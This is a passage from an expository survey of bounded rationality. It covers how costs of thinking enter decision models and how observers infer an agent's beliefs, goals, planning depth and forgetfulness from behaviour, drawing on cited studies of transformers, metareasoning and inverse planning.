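The linear map plays the same role as the interpretation map in the work of Virgo and colleagues, but the observer fits it to data, so it need only be approximately right. The network also predicts without choosing actions, so the result concerns beliefs and not goals. A good fit shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to make predictions.

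A transformer has access to its whole recent input, so it isn't short of memory in the way the driver is. But it is limited in how it can combine that input. Filtering computes each belief state from the one before. A transformer layer instead processes all positions at once, and its attention heads bring in information from earlier symbols by adding up separate contributions from them.

Suppose the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 before each sound, and the agent hears it on the left twice. The latest sound alone would raise the probability of "left" by 0.35, from 0.5 to 0.85. The earlier sound alone would raise it by only 0.28, since the tiger may have moved in the meantime. Adding both increases to 0.5 gives 1.13, which is too large to be a probability. Filtering gives 0.953, so a network that starts by adding the increases has to correct the sum afterwards.

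In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) modified the equations for optimal prediction so that each earlier symbol contributes separately to the belief update. They used the modified equations to predict how much attention a trained network would pay to each symbol and what shapes its activations would form partway through the computation. The trained networks matched these predictions closely. Their intermediate states differ from exact belief states in a regular way that follows from the architecture.

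With this method, the observer can describe how a system departs from Bayes' rule and derive that departure from a known limit, whereas the test for exact Bayesian reasoners can only reject such a system. So far the method depends on small networks and on artificial processes whose exact belief states researchers can calculate. For ordinary text, nobody knows the true hidden states.

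## Can the cost of thinking be part of the agent's decision?

The absent-minded driver has one memory state and can't get another, but agents can reduce other limits with effort. A player in the tiger game who tends to lose count can concentrate harder, and one who hasn't worked out the value of listening can take the time to do so. An observer who models such an agent with a constrained class has to fix in advance how hard the agent tries. The alternative, which McGregor and colleagues call the cost-theoretic approach, subtracts a penalty for thinking from the agent's reward, so the agent should think more when more is at stake.

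Theorists have put the price on information, on single calculations and on whole algorithms.

### A price on information

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from a default policy p₀, which gives the probability of each option before the agent has thought about the decision. Thinking changes p₀ into p, and the agent should choose the p that maximises

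Σₓ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent has moved from its default and is zero if it hasn't moved. The penalty per unit of divergence is 1/β.

Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm by assuming that the cost of narrowing down possibilities depends only on probabilities, is higher for less probable outcomes, and adds up over successive steps. Halving the possibilities twice must then cost twice as much as halving them once. In their physical analogy, squeezing a gas molecule into a quarter of its box takes twice as much work as squeezing it into half.

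To find the best p, suppose the agent shifts a tiny amount of probability from option y to option x. Its expected utility changes in proportion to U(x) − U(y), and its cost changes in proportion to (1/β)[log(p(x)/p₀(x)) − log(p(y)/p₀(y))]. At the optimum these changes cancel for every pair of options, so U(x) − (1/β) log(p(x)/p₀(x)) has the same value for all of them. Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z

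where Z is the sum of p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) over all the options and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two options with utilities 1 and 0, the default is even, and β = 2.

| Chance of choosing the better option | Expected utility | Cost of thinking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
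| 100% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The optimum is e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Making certain of the better option would raise expected utility by 0.12 but cost another 0.18.

With an even default, this formula is the same as the noisy choice rule, but β can now be read as the inverse of the penalty on thinking. An uneven default also fixes a fault of that rule, which cannot make a worse action more probable than a better one. Suppose a player in the tiger game habitually opens a door at a lead of two, so that opening has a default probability of 90%. At β = 1, she still opens 74% of the time, although listening is worth 1.16 more.

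The cost still doesn't reflect how hard a question is, because it depends only on how far the choice moves from the default. Ortega and Braun leave open how their cost relates to the time and memory an algorithm uses.

### Choosing what to notice

*A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) reads the divergence as the cost of acquiring information. Economists reached a similar formula by a different route. Christopher Sims proposed in *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003) that people can take in only a limited amount of information, measured as engineers measure the capacity of a telephone line, and that they choose what to spend it on. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015) put a price on this information and derived the probability of choosing action a in state s:

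P(a | s) ∝ P(a) exp(βU(a, s))

Here P(a) is how often the agent chooses action a, averaged over all states. It replaces the default policy, but the optimisation determines it, so the theorist doesn't choose it.

Before Anna looks for her keys, she can attend to clues about whether her flatmate has moved them. If she gets 1 for looking in the right place first and 0 otherwise, and β is 2, her best policy is to attend just enough to end up 88% sure of one place or the other. If she starts out 70% sure that the keys are in the cupboard, she attends to the clues and ends up looking there first 76% of the time. But if she starts out 98% sure, she is already above the 88% threshold and does best to ignore the clues. Doubling the value of being right would raise the threshold to 98.2%, so she would then attend to them a little.

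In a standard POMDP, the observation probabilities O are given. Here the agent chooses them, so an observer who sees Anna miss an obvious clue can suppose that it wasn't worth her attention, though she could also be hard of hearing or misjudge her flatmate. The observer can test the attention explanation by raising the stakes.

### A price on each calculation

The theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do, applies a penalty to individual computations, which explains why the player opens a door before she has finished her calculation. A penalty on information doesn't explain this, because she already has all the information she needs.

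Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to James Matheson and I. J. Good, who proposed it independently in 1968. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed it into a sequential decision problem. The state is a state of partial calculation, made up of the results the agent has so far. At each step, the agent can run another computation at cost c, or stop and take the action that looks best. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the same structure as a Markov decision process whose states are the agent's beliefs. The value of a computation is

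VOC(c, b) = Q(b, c) − maxₐ E[U(a) | b]

where Q(b, c) is the expected payoff from running c at belief state b and continuing optimally, after subtracting the cost of c and of any later computations. The second term is what the agent would get by acting now. It should stop when no computation has a positive value.

An example from Hay and colleagues can be put as a chess problem. A player has a safe move that wins half the time. She also has a sharp move that is either good, winning two games in three, or bad, winning one in three, and she considers these equally likely. She can play out the sharp move in her head, but each imagined game subtracts 0.005 of a win from her score. Each imagined win doubles the odds that the move is good and each loss halves them, so the odds depend only on the number of wins minus the number of losses.

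| Lead | Chance that the sharp move is good | Chance of winning if she moves now | Net value of imagining another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.509 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.532 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.556 | 0.565 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

She should continue until the lead is two in either direction, which takes 3.6 imagined games on average. There is no fixed maximum, since wins and losses can keep cancelling. But Hay and colleagues prove that the average number can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation, a bound of about 17 here.

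A simpler rule is to look only one computation ahead. A player who follows it, called a myopic player, imagines one game and then stops, whatever the result. If the first game was a win, a second win would only confirm her choice, and a loss would make both moves look equally good. One more game therefore can't improve her choice, although two more might. The myopic player gets 0.523 instead of 0.532.

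The same reasoning can make it reasonable for the tiger player to open a door at a lead of two. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that finishing the calculation would show listening to be better by about 1.16. Finishing is then worth about 0.23, and she should open the door without finishing if the effort would outweigh that gain. As with Savage's digit, the observer still has to treat her as uncertain about something that her own beliefs imply.

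### Watching people plan

Researchers can't observe which futures a person considers before she moves. A task that Frederick Callaway and colleagues used in 2022 had only eight possible routes, but a person could think about their parts in more than 2.7 billion different orders. The researchers therefore had participants click a mouse for each step of thought, so that the steps could be recorded. Participants moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web in which every location hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. They could click on a location to reveal its value, but each click delayed them by three seconds.

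In the first experiment, 95 people earned, per round, 0.92 points less than the maximum possible for their number of clicks and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned. They usually followed up whichever route looked best so far. That is roughly the optimal strategy in this web, so they might have been following a fixed habit.

In the second experiment, the researchers moved the large gains and losses. The best strategy was to check the first step of every path when these lay at the start, and to follow one path all the way when they lay at the end. The participants changed their strategy accordingly. In a third experiment, participants could click anywhere, and when the largest values lay at the end, they tended to start there and work backwards. A fourth experiment replaced the web with a road trip, in which participants typed city names to learn hotel prices. Across the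 four experiments, the optimal model predicted behaviour better than combinations of known rules of thumb in seven of eight environments.

Participants consistently departed from the optimal model in one way. When gains and losses were equally large everywhere, looking at nearby steps first had no advantage, but 92.4% of participants' clicks followed on from a step already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the model. The task made planning easier than it usually is, because the results stayed on the screen and participants didn't have to remember them.

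People can also save effort by simplifying the problem before they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, showed participants mazes with seven obstacles and asked which of these they took into account. A construal c is the set of obstacles that the planner includes. Its value is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan for a maze containing only the obstacles in c, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in c. Each step through the maze lowers U(π_c) by 1, so an obstacle is worth including if thinking about it saves more than one step.

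In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their ratings followed the model's predictions. Ho and colleagues then designed mazes with obstacles that lay far from the best route but still affected which route was best. They hid the obstacles once the dot moved, and afterwards asked people which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The model predicted how accurate and how confident people were.

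People might remember an obstacle only because they looked at it or passed it. To check this, Ho and colleagues had new participants either look at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing another task, or follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. The model still improved the predictions after the researchers accounted for the new participants' memories. It also did well when people had to hover over obstacles to reveal them, and when compared with ten other explanations, including distance from the route and ordinary search.

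Such a planner has no false belief about the obstacles, since all seven are in plain view and she could point to them if asked. An observer could still describe her in standard terms, as if she believed there were only two. Unlike that description, the model predicts which obstacles she will leave out. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses this to infer attention from behaviour.

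### A price on whole algorithms

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass have the agent choose a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer program, which then picks the action. Utility depends on the state of the world, the machine's input and output, and its complexity, which could be its running time.

Their framework can justify what *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) calls a "quick-and-dirty" algorithm for telling whether a number is prime. Suppose a person wins $10 for a right answer about a random number up to 10,000 and loses $10 for a wrong one. One program answers "not prime" without looking at the number. Only 1,229 of the numbers are prime, so it earns $7.54 on average. Another program tries to divide the number by each prime below 100 until one works. It is always right and needs about 5.3 divisions on average.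 If each division costs 30 cents of effort, the second program nets $8.42 on average and is the better choice. At 50 cents per division, it nets only $7.36, so answering without looking is better. An observer can still attribute a perfect understanding of prime numbers and the stakes to someone who answers without looking.

Accounting for the computation an agent uses also changes the value of information. In an example from *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), a secret worth $1,000,000 is locked in a safe. Learning the combination doesn't change the probability of any possible secret, so on the usual account it is irrelevant. But it saves the agent a long search, and a theory that accounts for computation can include that saving in the combination's value.

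The hard part is specifying which programs a mind can run and how much time and other resources they use. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) turns this into a research method for psychology. The researcher describes the problem a mental ability solves, proposes a set of mental operations and the resources each uses, and works out which algorithm solves the problem best within those assumptions. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. The method has been applied to anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to the number a person starts from. If adjusting an estimate takes time, it can be best to stop before the adjustment is complete.

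In *Holistic resource-rational analysis*, one of the replies published with the article, Haas and Klein (2020) object that the method looks at one mental process at a time, while processes compete for shared resources. For example, the best way to plan a route may depend on whether the planner is also trying to remember a phone number. The costs in the model would then have to depend on everything else the mind is doing. Haas and Klein add that processes also compete during a person's development and during evolution.

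Resource-rational accounts also have difficulty explaining why people sometimes become more confident in a belief after seeing evidence against it. In 1956, Leon Festinger and colleagues described members of a cult who predicted the end of the world and became more convinced after the date passed. Saving effort could explain why someone ignores contrary evidence, but not why she would put effort into updating in the opposite direction. A resource-rational account would have to give her some other reason, such as the value of keeping her place in the group, and her limited resources would then no longer be the explanation.

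Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, accepts resource-rational analysis as a method but objects that it sometimes turns into a claim that people really do use their resources optimally. Lieder and Griffiths respond by defending the analysis as a methodological advance. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, also finds the method convincing, but is not convinced that it shows how people ought to think.

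### Deciding how much to think

The chess player did best by stopping at a lead of two, but finding that rule requires solving a system of equations. Following it is worth only 0.032 of a win more than making the safe move at once, which equals the penalty for imagining about six games. If finding the rule takes more effort than that, she does worse by looking for it. She could first decide whether to look, but that decision also takes effort, as does deciding whether to make it, and so on without end. John Conlisk discussed this regress in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996).

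Choosing how to think also takes computation, which is a problem for most of the models above. To find the best construal of a maze, Ho and colleagues planned a route for each of the 128 subsets of its seven obstacles, which is far more work than planning once with all seven. They say this isn't meant to describe how people find one. In Callaway's first experiment, the problem of what to click had more than four billion states, while the spider's problem had 17. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that they don't count the computation the agent would need to work out which machine is best.

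Barton Lipman gave a mathematical reply in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). Under certain assumptions, a theorist can put all the levels of deciding into one model and represent the agent as making a single optimal choice. So the idea of optimal thinking is coherent, but the agent still has no procedure for finding the optimum.

A more practical reply is to stop the regress early. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes that the value of computation is generally intractable but can be approximated. One approximation, looking one step ahead, gives the chess player 0.023 of the possible gain of 0.032. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) acknowledges that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because it reaches the same decision with more computation, but argues that a little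 metareasoning can do better than either. This is good advice for a programmer but less convincing as an account of people, since Callaway and colleagues found that the one-step rule predicted their participants' clicks poorly.

People may instead learn when to stop thinking. If finding the chess player's rule takes as much effort as 1,000 imagined games, using the rule saves that much effort after about 160 similar positions, and evolution could spread the effort of finding it over many generations. This is plausible for familiar problems, but Callaway's participants adapted within minutes to tasks they had never seen, and nobody yet knows how they learned so fast.

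Ortega and Braun avoid the regress with an agent that doesn't reason about its limits. It draws options at random, keeps the best one so far and stops when its resources run out. With two equally likely options, an agent that draws three times finds the better one 87.5% of the time, close to the 88% that the formula gives for β = 2. They prove that the match becomes very close as the number of draws grows. An observer can therefore describe the agent as trading utility against the cost of thinking, even though it never calculates that trade-off.

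I find no way to read this reply as saving the literal claim that the agent decides how much to think.

Something other than the agent's own reasoning has to explain why it makes three draws rather than thirty. Learning or natural selection might explain it, but an observer who says that three is the best number needs evidence for that.

### Can a cost explain anything?

If the theorist is free to choose the cost, almost any behaviour comes out as optimal. With Ortega and Braun's formula, this takes one line. For any choice probabilities p above zero and any utilities U, set the default to

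p₀(x) ∝ p(x) exp(−βU(x))

and p is exactly what the agent should do. Suppose someone picks an option worth 0 over an option worth 1 in 99 cases out of 100. With β = 2, a default that gives the better option a probability of 0.14% makes this behaviour optimal.

However, the same default also predicts how this person will choose in other cases. If the better option becomes worth 2, they should choose it 6.9% of the time. Observations can prove the observer wrong only if the observer keeps the default and β fixed instead of adjusting them after every observation.

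If the cost of thinking stays the same from one task to the next, some behaviour is inconsistent with every possible cost. Suppose a person answers 90% of questions correctly when a right answer pays $1, but only 60% of equally hard questions when it pays $10. Her first choice implies that the extra accuracy costs her at most 30 cents of effort per question, because otherwise she would have settled for 60%. Her second implies that it costs at least $3, because otherwise she would have aimed for 90%, so no single cost can explain both choices.

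Economists call checks like this revealed-preference tests. The classic one, Afriat's theorem, applies to shoppers. For example, if a shopper spends $4 on bread when bread costs $2 and apples cost $1, and $4 on apples when the prices are swapped, she could each time have bought the other day's shopping for half the money. She therefore can't be maximising any utility that rises with both goods. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) extends such tests to agents that also optimise what they observe.

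These tests only work if the observer holds the cost of thinking fixed across situations. People sometimes perform worse when the stakes are high, and a defender of the model could say that pressure raises the cost of thinking. That may be true, but if the cost can change with the stakes, the $1 and $10 questions no longer test the model. Rahnev therefore asks for models without free parameters, in which the researcher measures each person's limits separately before predicting her choices.

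Ho and colleagues came close to this in their main predictions, which they registered in advance with the cost of an obstacle and the amount of noise already fixed. Callaway and colleagues fitted the cost of a click to each participant, but checked the model on rounds they hadn't used for fitting. After finding that people preferred to look at nearby steps first, they added a bias towards forward search, the kind of repair that critics worry about. The bias also improved predictions for the road trip, a new task with different materials, so it was probably more than a patch for one experiment.

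## How are an agent's beliefs and limits inferred from its behaviour?

Callaway and colleagues could estimate what a click cost each participant because they knew the points at stake and what every click had revealed. Most observers know much less. Someone who watches Anna look for her keys sees only where she goes, and must infer from that what she wants, what she believes and how far ahead she thinks.

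Inverse planning is a way to do this with Bayes' rule. The observer lists candidate explanations, each made up of a starting belief state b₀, a reward function R and, if the observer allows for limits, a limit θ such as a planning depth. For each candidate, the observer solves the planning problem and finds how probable each action would be for such an agent. The observer then gives more weight to candidates that made the agent's actual actions probable:

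P(b₀, R, θ | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(b₀, R, θ) × Πₜ P(aₜ | bₜ, R, θ)

The first factor on the right is the prior, or how plausible the candidate was before the agent acted. The second is the product of the probabilities of all the actions, where bₜ is the belief state the agent would have reached by step t.

### The missing food truck

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether people reason this way. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. The campus has two spots where trucks can park. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he wanted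 Mexican food and had expected to find it in the far spot, although the Mexican truck never appears.

The formula gives the same conclusion in a simplified version of the example. Suppose the student's favourite truck is worth 20 to him, the Korean truck is worth 10 if it isn't his favourite, and any other truck is worth nothing. Each step subtracts 1. The Korean truck is two steps from his office, and the far spot is six steps from both. He is 90% sure which of the other two trucks is in the far spot. The observer initially considers all six combinations of favourite and expectation equally likely, and uses the noisy choice rule with β = 0.5.

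| Favourite | Truck he expects in the far spot | Chance of walking past the Korean truck | Chance of then turning back from the Lebanese truck | Probability after both actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.967 |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.015 | 0.881 | 0.016 |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.900 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.015 | 0.0003 | Almost 0 |
| Korean | Either | 0.007 | 0.999 | 0.016 in total |

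When he walks past the Korean truck, two explanations remain, each with a probability of about 49%. Either he wants Mexican food and expects to find it behind the building, or he wants Lebanese food and expects to find that there. When he turns away from the Lebanese truck, only the first explanation remains plausible.

If he had gone straight to the Korean truck, the observer would have learnt less. The probability that it was his favourite would have risen from 33% to 48%. The observer could not have told which truck he expected in the far spot, since an action reveals a belief only if the agent would have acted differently without that belief.

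### Comparing the model with people's judgements

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of this kind. They rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Baker and colleagues gave their model the campus layout, the student's line of sight and the penalty for each step, and used it to infer his liking for each truck and his starting belief. They fitted β to the participants' ratings, so β describes how reliable people expect others to be.

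They compared the full model with three simpler ones on 73 animations. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the average ratings, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| Model | Simplification | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | None | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | The student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
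| NoCost | Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic | Ratings depend only on which way he walks | 0.62 | 0.77 |

TrueBelief and NoCost fail almost completely at predicting beliefs, but they predict desires fairly well because people usually walk towards what they want. MotionHeuristic predicts beliefs about as well as the full model, although it has no theory of minds and uses only ten weights fitted to the ratings. Baker and colleagues point out that these predictions fall into two clusters with little variation inside them, and that MotionHeuristic predicts desires worse than any of the other models.

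When the predictions and ratings are averaged within seven basic types of scenario, the full model's correlations rise to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. The types differ in how many trucks are present and in what the student does, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot first. Within a type, moving a wall or the starting point barely changed people's ratings of desires, and the model's detailed predictions had no significant relation to those ratings. The detailed predictions did help a little in predicting ratings of beliefs. So the experiment is good evidence that people distinguish these seven types as the model does, and weaker evidence that they do the finer calculations.

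Baker and colleagues' 2011 paper reported correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The model therefore fitted beliefs less well than desires in both papers, and the later figures for individual animations are hardly better than the 2011 ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2011 analysis used 54 animations that showed the whole walk, including some for which the model had no rational explanation. Both papers describe 78 animations and 17 participants, six women and eleven men, with one man excluded for misunderstanding the instructions. They probably analyse the same data, so the second result shouldn't count as a replication of the first.

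The second experiment in the 2017 paper was a new and harder test of MotionHeuristic. The 176 participants couldn't see the food carts. They knew that the student preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. They had to infer each cart's location from his path alone. In one case, he sees the north spot, walks until he can see the west one, and then returns to the north. People inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart, which must have been closed, was in the west, which leaves the Colombian cart in the east, where he never looked.

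Across 19 paths, the full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for TrueBelief, 0.46 for NoCost and 0.61 for MotionHeuristic, despite the latter's 48 fitted weights. The full model had no special rule for inferring the state of the world from someone's behaviour, which makes it a more convincing account of how people make these judgements.

Both experiments measure how well the model predicts what onlookers think. The student is a cartoon triangle, so there is no fact about what he believed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their model could describe what people assume about others correctly but be wrong about how people behave, because onlookers may expect others to be more rational than they are.

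People also use such inferences when deciding what to do. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), people hunted for treasure in a maze. At each step, they could explore for themselves or, for a smaller penalty, watch another player who knew where everything was. A model inferred the other player's goal and compared the value of watching with that of exploring. The time it spent watching had a correlation of 0.83 with the time people spent. On one map, people watched for 2.9 steps on average and the model for about 3. When the map had two more places to search, both watched for 7. Overall, people watched slightly longer than the model. Ying and colleagues suggest that people may have allowed for the chance that the last step they saw was a mistake.

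### When the agent's observations are hidden

In the first food-truck experiment, the observer can see everything the student sees. A neuroscientist studying an animal controls the apparatus and records the animal's movements, but she doesn't know what the animal noticed. Inverse rational control is a form of inverse planning for this situation.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) frames the problem as a POMDP. The experimenter knows the true states and the animal's actions, and assumes that the animal solves some POMDP optimally. She then infers the most probable parameters for the animal's rewards (R), its model of how the world changes (T) and its model of how reliable its senses are (O). She also estimates the animal's beliefs at each moment. Two older methods solve only part of this problem. Inverse reinforcement learning infers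 the rewards but assumes that the agent's model of the world is known, while inverse optimal control infers that model but assumes that the rewards are known.

An observer can sometimes infer an agent's beliefs without seeing its observations. Suppose a player in the tiger game listens through headphones, so the observer sees only how often she listens and which door she opens. The observer thinks that she opens at a lead of either two or three and makes no slips. She listens four times and opens the right-hand door. She must be using a lead of two, since a lead of three can arise only after an odd number of sounds. Her first two sounds must have cancelled, or she would have stopped there, and the last two must have come from the left. The observer can therefore tell that her belief that the tiger was on the left was 0.5 after the second sound and 0.97 after the fourth. When the behaviour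 doesn't determine the agent's beliefs, the observer has to average over all the observations the agent might have made.

*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applied the method to a foraging task in which an agent must track past rewards as well as current observations. Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020) extended it to continuous movement and replaced exact filtering with simpler methods, such as the extended Kalman filter, which stores a belief as a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty. The model therefore assumes a limit on how the agent represents beliefs. The experimenter infers the animal's picture of the world given that limit, but doesn't infer the limit itself.

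### Goals behind failed plans

False beliefs explain many mistakes, but people also make mistakes when their beliefs are correct. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) allowed for time inconsistency as well as false beliefs. Suppose someone values a sum of money by dividing it by one plus the number of days until she gets it. On Monday, $15 due on Saturday is worth 2.50 to her and $10 due on Friday is worth 2, so she says she will wait for the larger sum. On Friday, the $10 is worth 10 and the $15 only 7.50, so she takes the $10. An observer who assumes that she sticks to her plans will conclude that she prefers the smaller sum, while one who allows for time inconsistency can also explain what she said on Monday.

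Other mistakes come from planning too little. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled an agent that searches for a plan until it exhausts a limited budget, carries out whatever partial plan it has found, and then searches again. The budget varies randomly from one search to the next. The observer doesn't know the budget, so it considers many possible plans for each goal. To save work, it extends these plans only as the agent takes new actions.

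In a model that allows for limited planning, a failed plan can still be good evidence of a goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that wants a red gem behind locked doors. Each key works only once. The agent uses its key on the first door without collecting two others it will need, and can no longer reach the gem. An agent that wanted the red gem and planned perfectly would never do this. When the first door opens, the standard noisy-choice model therefore lowers the probability that the goal is the red gem and raises the probability that it is a yellow gem that needs no key. Human onlookers inferred at once that the agent wanted the red gem, as did the model with limited planning.

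Alanqary and colleagues added two other kinds of mistake. An agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, or carry out an action it didn't intend. In their second task, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spells "paer", people infer that it wants "pear", but the noisy-choice model gives a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there.

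They took the layout, the list of possible goals and the planning method as known, and inferred only the goal. Each task had 16 sequences of actions. The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 for the gems (18 participants) and 0.86 for the blocks (27 participants). It had the highest overall correlation in both tasks, but not for every kind of mistake. Models with only action errors did slightly better on the gem sequences that contained only such errors. With the blocks, the noisy-choice model did well even on planning mistakes, perhaps because the agent corrected them within a move or two. Noise explains small detours well enough, but limited planning matters when a mistake lasts or can't be undone.

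The participants didn't always notice the mistakes that the model allows for. When asked whether the agent had made a mistake, they spotted 81% of the mistakes in the gem task and 70% in the blocks task. They correctly identified unintended actions only 20% of the time. Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people can infer an agent's goal from behaviour that includes a mistake without consciously recognising the mistake.

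### Estimating how far someone plans

Alanqary and colleagues used the same average budget and error rates for every agent, and chose them to fit the onlookers' judgements. They could therefore recognise an agent's goal despite its limits, but they didn't infer whether one agent planned further than another. An observer can infer this by treating each agent's limit as another unknown.

In the one-shot tiger game, for example, suppose a player understands the rules but looks only a few sounds ahead. At a lead of two, opening is worth 6.68. If she looks at most two sounds ahead, listening seems worth only 5.68, so she opens. If she looks three ahead, she sees that she could recover from a contrary sound by listening further. Listening then seems worth 7.14, so she listens.

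| Further sounds considered | Lead at which she opens a door |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 or more | 3 |

Suppose the observer considers these three types of player equally likely and assumes that any player does the opposite of what she planned 5% of the time. If the player hears two sounds from the left and opens the right-hand door, the probability that she considers exactly two sounds rises to 90%. A second game like this raises it to 99%. If a player waits for a lead of three, the observer can infer only that she considers three or more sounds, because planning further ahead no longer changes what she does.

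Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, applied this idea to larger problems. They assume that people reason with an algorithm that works in rounds, and that each person has a budget, which is the number of rounds they run before stopping. The method infers this budget together with the person's goal. They tested it on inferring people's goals from their routes, working out what speakers meant, and predicting people's next moves in chess. It did as well as the noisy-choice model or better.

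The inferred budgets correlated with measures of the player's skill, the partner's skill and the difficulty of the task. The food-truck and gem experiments couldn't provide this kind of evidence. A player's skill can be measured without the model, so the correlation suggests that the budget reflects something real about the player and doesn't just make the predictions fit.

### Inferring how much someone forgets

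A limited planner can have perfectly accurate beliefs, but an agent that forgets will often have inaccurate ones. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) give the example of someone who searches several unlikely places for her phone because she has forgotten where she last used it. They model such a person as an agent that applies Bayes' rule correctly to a faulty memory.

Their test used a T-shaped maze. The agent starts in a hallway with a room at the bottom, which contains an object such as a ball, and a corridor at the top with an object at each end. It earns a reward for reaching the object that matches the one in the room, and a larger reward for getting there quickly. It can see only the squares around it, so it has to look into the room and then remember what it saw. At every step, each remembered sighting of the object is erased with probability θ.

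After each step, the agent recalculates its belief from everything it still remembers. Once it has lost its last memory of the ball, it again thinks that either end might be correct, although it has seen nothing to change its mind. Ordinary Bayesian filtering never works this way, because it doesn't need to revisit past observations.

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of eleven values of θ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The resulting agents behaved in recognisably different ways:

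- With θ = 0, the agent looked into the room once and went straight to the correct end.
- With θ = 0.4, it looked at the object for longer before leaving.
- With θ = 0.7, it forgot the object on the way and went back to check.
- With θ = 1, it didn't visit the room at all and guessed.

The longer look makes sense because the agent is more likely to remember at least one of several sightings than to remember a single one. At θ = 0.4, it remembers a single sighting after three steps with probability 0.22, but if it has four sightings of that age, it remembers at least one with probability 0.62.

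Zhu and colleagues describe their agents as acting optimally on biased beliefs, but the agents also take precautions against forgetting. Because each policy was trained with a particular rate of forgetting, the agents look at the ball for longer than they would need to if they expected to keep their memories. Forgetting therefore changes an agent's plans as well as distorting its beliefs, so an observer can recognise a forgetful agent from its precautions before it has forgotten anything.

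To infer θ, the observer needs to know how the maze works, what the agent has seen and done, and what form its forgetting takes. The observer doesn't know the rate of forgetting or what the agent currently remembers. For each possible θ, a program keeps a collection of memories the agent might have. At every step, it lets some of these memories decay at the rate given by θ, works out the belief each collection would produce, and calculates how probable the agent's actual move would be given that belief. The program gives more weight to values of θ that consistently make the agent's moves probable.

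In simulations covering all eleven values, the average error in the estimate of θ after 100 steps was 0.0087, compared with 0.27 for always guessing 0.5. After 45 steps, the error was 90% lower than after the first. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the true value was 0.4, and the program took a while to distinguish it from 0.6 because agents with these rates often act alike. The program did worse when the agent's choices were very noisy.

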